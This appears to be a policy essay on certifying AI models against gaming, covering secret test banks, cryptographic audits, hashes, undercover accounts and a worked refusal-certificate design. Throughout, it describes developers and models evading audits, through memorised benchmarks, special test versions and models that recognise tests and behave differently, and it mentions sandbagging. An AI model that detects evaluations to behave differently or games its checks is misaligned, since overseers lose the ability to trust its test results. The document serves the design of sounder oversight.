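*The Compelling Need for Shared Responsibility of AI Oversight* (Ratwani, Classen and Longhurst, 2024), a two-page commentary in the medical journal JAMA, applies the lessons of health IT certification to medical AI and argues that developers and users should share the work of testing. All three researchers knew the failures of health IT certification well. Ratwani's group had found the incomplete usability reports, and Classen had led the ten-year analysis of Leapfrog scores.

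This Week Health's *Shared Responsibility of AI Oversight* describes a proposal for national laboratories to test and certify AI tools. Developers would have to use data from diverse patients and show meaningful benefits in real clinics before a regulator approved a tool. Longhurst's slides, *Supporting Health AI for Impact*, also list recommendations to give the FDA more power to demand data on patients' outcomes and monitor products already on sale, and to have CMS require hospitals to test and monitor AI tools themselves.

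A requirement to show benefits to patients is very hard to game, because memorising test answers does not improve anyone's health. But it is slow and expensive to meet, and a general-purpose chatbot has thousands of uses with no single outcome to measure. The case for local testing is stronger, because Leapfrog scores varied widely between hospitals with the same software. The laboratories could face the same pressures as the EHR testers, though, so they would need the safeguards described below.

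### Secret questions

eClinicalWorks allegedly memorised sixteen drug codes, and some AI models have memorised whole benchmarks. The remedy is a large bank of secret questions, from which the examiner draws a new random sample for each test.

The sampling formulas make this the best-supported safeguard, as long as the questions stay secret. So far, AI benchmarks have not stayed useful for long. On BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmarks, 26 benchmarks had a median longevity score of 5 out of 100, according to MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026). MLCommons cites the figure to promote its own benchmark, AILuminate, which tests how models respond to hazardous requests. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and another 12,000 private ones for the official test.

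If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can see each test question as it arrives. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies promise not to view, keep or train on test questions without the auditor's consent. It also suggests planting distinctive text among the questions, which could reveal that a developer had trained a model on them.

A developer that can see an auditor's test queries can change its responses to them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. It then ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found, which made the regulators' search results look clean without any general filter for scams.

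A company may need to change very few answers to game an audit. Suppose an auditor checks whether software approves two groups of people at similar rates, and asks about 200 people from each group. The company can shrink the measured gap by one percentage point by changing two of the 400 answers.

Godinot and colleagues propose that the company answer many more questions than the auditor will count, with cryptography hiding which ones count. The company then has to falsify many more answers to be reasonably sure of passing. The auditor also includes *k* questions whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from using the public product. If the company falsifies *m* of *n* answers and cannot recognise the known questions, the auditor catches it with probability 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)ᵏ. With 20 known questions among 400, the chance of catching the company is about 10% if it falsifies two answers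 and 88% if it falsifies 40. The paper focuses mainly on yes-or-no decisions, and a chatbot's free-form answers would be harder to check this way.

Developers may object to a test they have never seen. The examiner can publish practice questions in advance and the real questions after retiring them, except on subjects such as biological weapons, where the questions may be dangerous.

### The model that customers use

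To rule out special test versions, like the one Meta entered on LMArena, an AI certificate has to cover everything that shapes the answers: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the developer's standing instructions, the tools the model can use and the filters around it. The examiner can record a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

But a customer who reaches the model over the internet cannot compute the hash. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) looked for ways to tell from a model's output whether the provider had substituted another model, and found no software method that works generally against a determined provider. The provider can send only some requests to the cheaper model, or recognise well-known test questions. Even researchers may not know which model they are testing. *AEX* (2026) cites an audit that found 17 unofficial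 services, all claiming to work like the official ones, in 187 research papers.

Secure hardware may eventually solve this. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a sealed part of a computer that even its owner cannot read or change:

1. The developer loads the encrypted model, and the auditor loads the encrypted test.
2. The secure hardware runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
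3. A customer later uses the model inside similar hardware, which refuses to run it if the hash does not match.

The prototype worked, but with a small, compressed model. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues think that newer secure processors could cut the overhead to about five times. Users would still have to trust the hardware's maker.

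Until this is practical for large models, an examiner can open ordinary customer accounts and use them to repeat part of the test. The accounts must not stand out, because a company that can spot an auditor's requests can answer them with a different model, as *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) explains.

Models also change after certification. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a certificate should lapse or drop a level automatically when the conditions behind it change, but acknowledges that nobody has agreed on how big a change must be to count. A full retest after every edit would cost too much. New weights, a new tool or a weaker filter could trigger a full test, and a small edit to the instructions a short automated one.

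### A record of every attempt

An examiner can discourage repeated attempts, like those alleged at Viztek, by registering each attempt before it starts, fixing the pass mark in advance and publishing the failures along with the pass. The chance of passing at least once rises with the number of attempts, which is good evidence that these steps are worth taking.

The main objection to logging attempts is that a careful developer who tests often would look worse than a careless one. The examiner could log only attempts on the secret questions and allow unlimited practice on public ones, as long as the two sets stay separate. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes a practice test that uses the same private scoring system as the official AILuminate test and about half of the full set of prompts. This helps honest developers prepare, but a less honest one could adjust its model until it did well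 in practice and then pass the official test at the first attempt.

### Examiners the developer does not choose

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor, though about two-thirds of the audits were only proposals or concepts.

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for assigning auditors, paying them from a central pool and repeating some of their checks. The main problem is where to get the money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the leading companies pay into a common fund, starting with the members of their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. No auditor would then depend on a single developer, but the industry could still shrink the fund if it disliked the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* also mentions insurers, levies and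 pools run by regulators, but recommends none of them because there is so little evidence.

Developers might reasonably worry about getting an examiner who does not understand their model. A regulator could address this concern by drawing names only from a list of examiners qualified for that kind of test.

Factors other than money can also compromise an auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system it audits, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, because strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another.

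Shared technology matters because auditors increasingly use AI models to judge other models' answers, and related models tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* AI judges have a correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones, so choosing judges from different companies may help less than expected.

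Even an independent auditor needs time and access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The paper sets out three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings and retrain it. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access would help evaluators find dangerous abilities they would otherwise miss.

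### Checks on the model in use

A model that recognises tests may behave differently with real customers, so somebody has to check how it behaves in real use. An examiner could send unannounced requests from ordinary accounts. It could also run software inside the developer's systems that searches real conversations for failures and reports only the totals, which would protect users' privacy.

Road tests of Volkswagen's cars are strong evidence for checks of this kind, but the EHR program handled such checks badly. *Meaningfully meeting the interoperability mandate* examined the real world testing that the largest EHR developers reported for 2022 and 2023. Their measures generally did not show whether the software could pass patients' records between providers in practice. The review suggests that certification bodies checked the reports for completeness but not for rigor. Co and colleagues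 write that the program's checks after installation "were never effective." The examiner, not the developer, should therefore choose what to measure and where.

A developer could close undercover testers' accounts on the grounds that the testing breaks its terms of use. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours, which are legal protections for people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules.

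### Whistleblowers and liability

In four of the five main EHR cases, the people who sued had worked with the software. An AI company's staff would also be the most likely to know about a special test version or a hidden failure, but they can't report that a model recognizes tests if they haven't noticed it.

Illinois already protects these whistleblowers but does not pay them. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests bounties at its highest level of assurance. A share of the penalty would be a small incentive under current state laws, because even a fifth of a $1 million fine is only $200,000. Rewards may also attract weak complaints, but fewer if whistleblowers are paid only when the government recovers money.

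Liability gives developers a reason not to lie and auditors a reason to look carefully. But auditors are much smaller than the companies they examine, and if one bad audit could bankrupt them, they might refuse the riskiest models, which most need an audit. A fair compromise would protect an auditor that followed accepted practice but not one that ignored warning signs. Europe's highest court drew roughly this line in the breast implant case. *Frontier AI Auditing* also cites research from finance in which audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign them.

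### What nobody tested

Buyers of EHRs could not easily tell which functions a laboratory had tested. An AI certificate should make this obvious. One of the sample conclusions in *Frontier AI Auditing* begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access", so the reader knows how little time and access the auditor had.

Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to include whether the observation was complete, which cases it came from, and what the auditor left out and why. Even tamper-proof records need this information, because a genuine signed log could stop after the first thousand words of each answer and miss a dangerous part that may come later.

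Many readers will ignore a long list of exclusions. The most important limits therefore belong in the certified claim itself.

### A certificate for refusing dangerous requests

Suppose a developer wants a certificate that its chatbot will not help anyone make a biological weapon. That claim is too broad to test. A testable claim would be that when a user of the public chatbot asks in English for help making a biological weapon, in one message and without trying to trick it, the chatbot gives useful help less than 1% of the time. The examiner needs a second claim, for example that the chatbot answers at least 95% of ordinary biology questions, because otherwise a chatbot that refused everything would pass.

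Specialists write several thousand secret requests. The examiner draws 720 of them at random and allows two failures. If the chatbot's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing is

P = (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰ + 720*p*(1 − *p*)⁷¹⁹ + 258,840*p*²(1 − *p*)⁷¹⁸.

The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two failures. A chatbot that gives useful help 1% of the time passes 2.5% of the time, while one that gives it 0.1% of the time passes 96% of the time. AILuminate has too few private prompts to allow a second attempt with new questions. If MLCommons spread them evenly over its 12 hazard categories, each would have about 1,000.

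An AI judge from another company sorts the answers. Specialists then review every doubtful answer and a random sample of the others.

The developer gets two attempts a year, each with new requests, and the certificate lists both. A chatbot with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing at least once in two attempts. With twenty attempts, the chance would be 40%.

So far the test covers only people who ask directly. MLCommons has a separate draft benchmark that measures how much less safely a model behaves when users try to trick it. For this certificate, skilled testers could spend 200 hours trying to get useful help, and the certificate would report how many times they succeeded. A percentage would be misleading, because an attacker who finds one trick that works can keep using it.

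The certificate lists hashes of the weights, instructions, filters and tools. It expires after a year, or earlier if the developer makes a major change. The developer pays a fixed fee to a regulator, which picks the examiner at random from a qualified list. A second team repeats a fifth of the test with new requests.

After release, the examiner sends 60 requests a month from ordinary accounts. If an update has raised the failure rate to 5%, the chance of at least one failure that month is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Even a chatbot with a 0.1% failure rate would fail at least once in about 6% of months, so one failure should lead to a full retest, not immediate withdrawal.

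Some gaming would still be possible:

| Kind of gaming | What limits it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Secret requests and new draws | The developer could save the requests and train on them |
| Special test version | Hashes and ordinary accounts | The developer might identify the examiner's accounts |
| Repeated attempts | Two logged attempts a year | Unlimited rehearsal on similar requests |
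| Lenient examiner | Regulator's choice and a second team | Examiners may hope for a job with the developer |
| Model recognises the test | Ordinary accounts and realistic wording | A blunt request for a weapon may always look like a test |
| Narrow claim | Limits written into the claim | Users can ask in another language or split a request into harmless-looking parts |

The last two are the most serious, because a competent attacker would probably not ask bluntly. A refusal certificate does avoid sandbagging, since a model passes the test by refusing. But the certificate would mean very little if the developer published the weights or somebody stole them, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

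### The costs

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, very roughly, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, the next level $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20% for one earning $5 million. Developers of medical AI already complain that certification is too complex and expensive for small businesses, according to *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*. Regulators could scale the fees to revenue or exempt low-risk products. Exempting every small firm would be a mistake, because small firms can also build dangerous models.

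Qualified examiners are also scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that probably only a few hundred people evaluate the safety of frontier models full-time. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* reports that too few notified bodies can assess medical AI, which makes approval times unpredictable. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that audit methods are also struggling to keep pace with the models. If governments required thorough audits of every developer at once, they would probably get superficial ones, so it makes sense to start with the largest developers.

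Giving outsiders deep access to a model creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could learn how to get past the model's safeguards, work out parts of its design or carry knowledge to a competitor. They think companies can manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. The refusal certificate would avoid much of the risk because the examiner mainly needs the access a customer has.

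False reassurance may be the hardest problem to avoid. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* found that many physicians assume the hospital or the manufacturer has already checked an AI tool. Yet Ratwani called the number of errors and possible safety problems in new medical AI "staggering", according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). A certificate could make these physicians even less likely to check, which is another reason to make hospitals test the tools themselves.

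### Disclosure, lawsuits or government testing

Some critics doubt that private certificates are worth these costs. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

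One alternative is to make developers publish their test results and let outsiders judge them. This is cheap and leaves no certifier for a developer to influence. It can work, as Ratwani's team showed with the EHR vendors' usability reports. But developers still run the tests and write the reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that many of the details that matter are confidential for good reasons and take an expert to interpret.

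Another option is to make developers pay for the harm their models cause. They would then have a reason to look for dangers that no test covers, and their liability would not depend on a test they could rig. But victims would have to prove what caused the harm, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. EHR vendors risked triple damages, and five of them still allegedly gave false assurances about their software.

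Governments could also test models themselves, as the European Commission now can. The Center for Democracy and Technology describes some proposals for a government body to approve AI systems before release. Government examiners would not depend on developers for work and could use classified knowledge of weapons. But *Frontier AI Auditing* doubts that governments alone would have enough expertise, staff and speed. Politicians might also press an agency to go easy on a favoured company.

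Government testing looks like the better choice for the biological weapons certificate, because few private firms could safely keep thousands of dangerous questions. It would be much less practical for a sepsis alert, which needs testing at every hospital that uses it.
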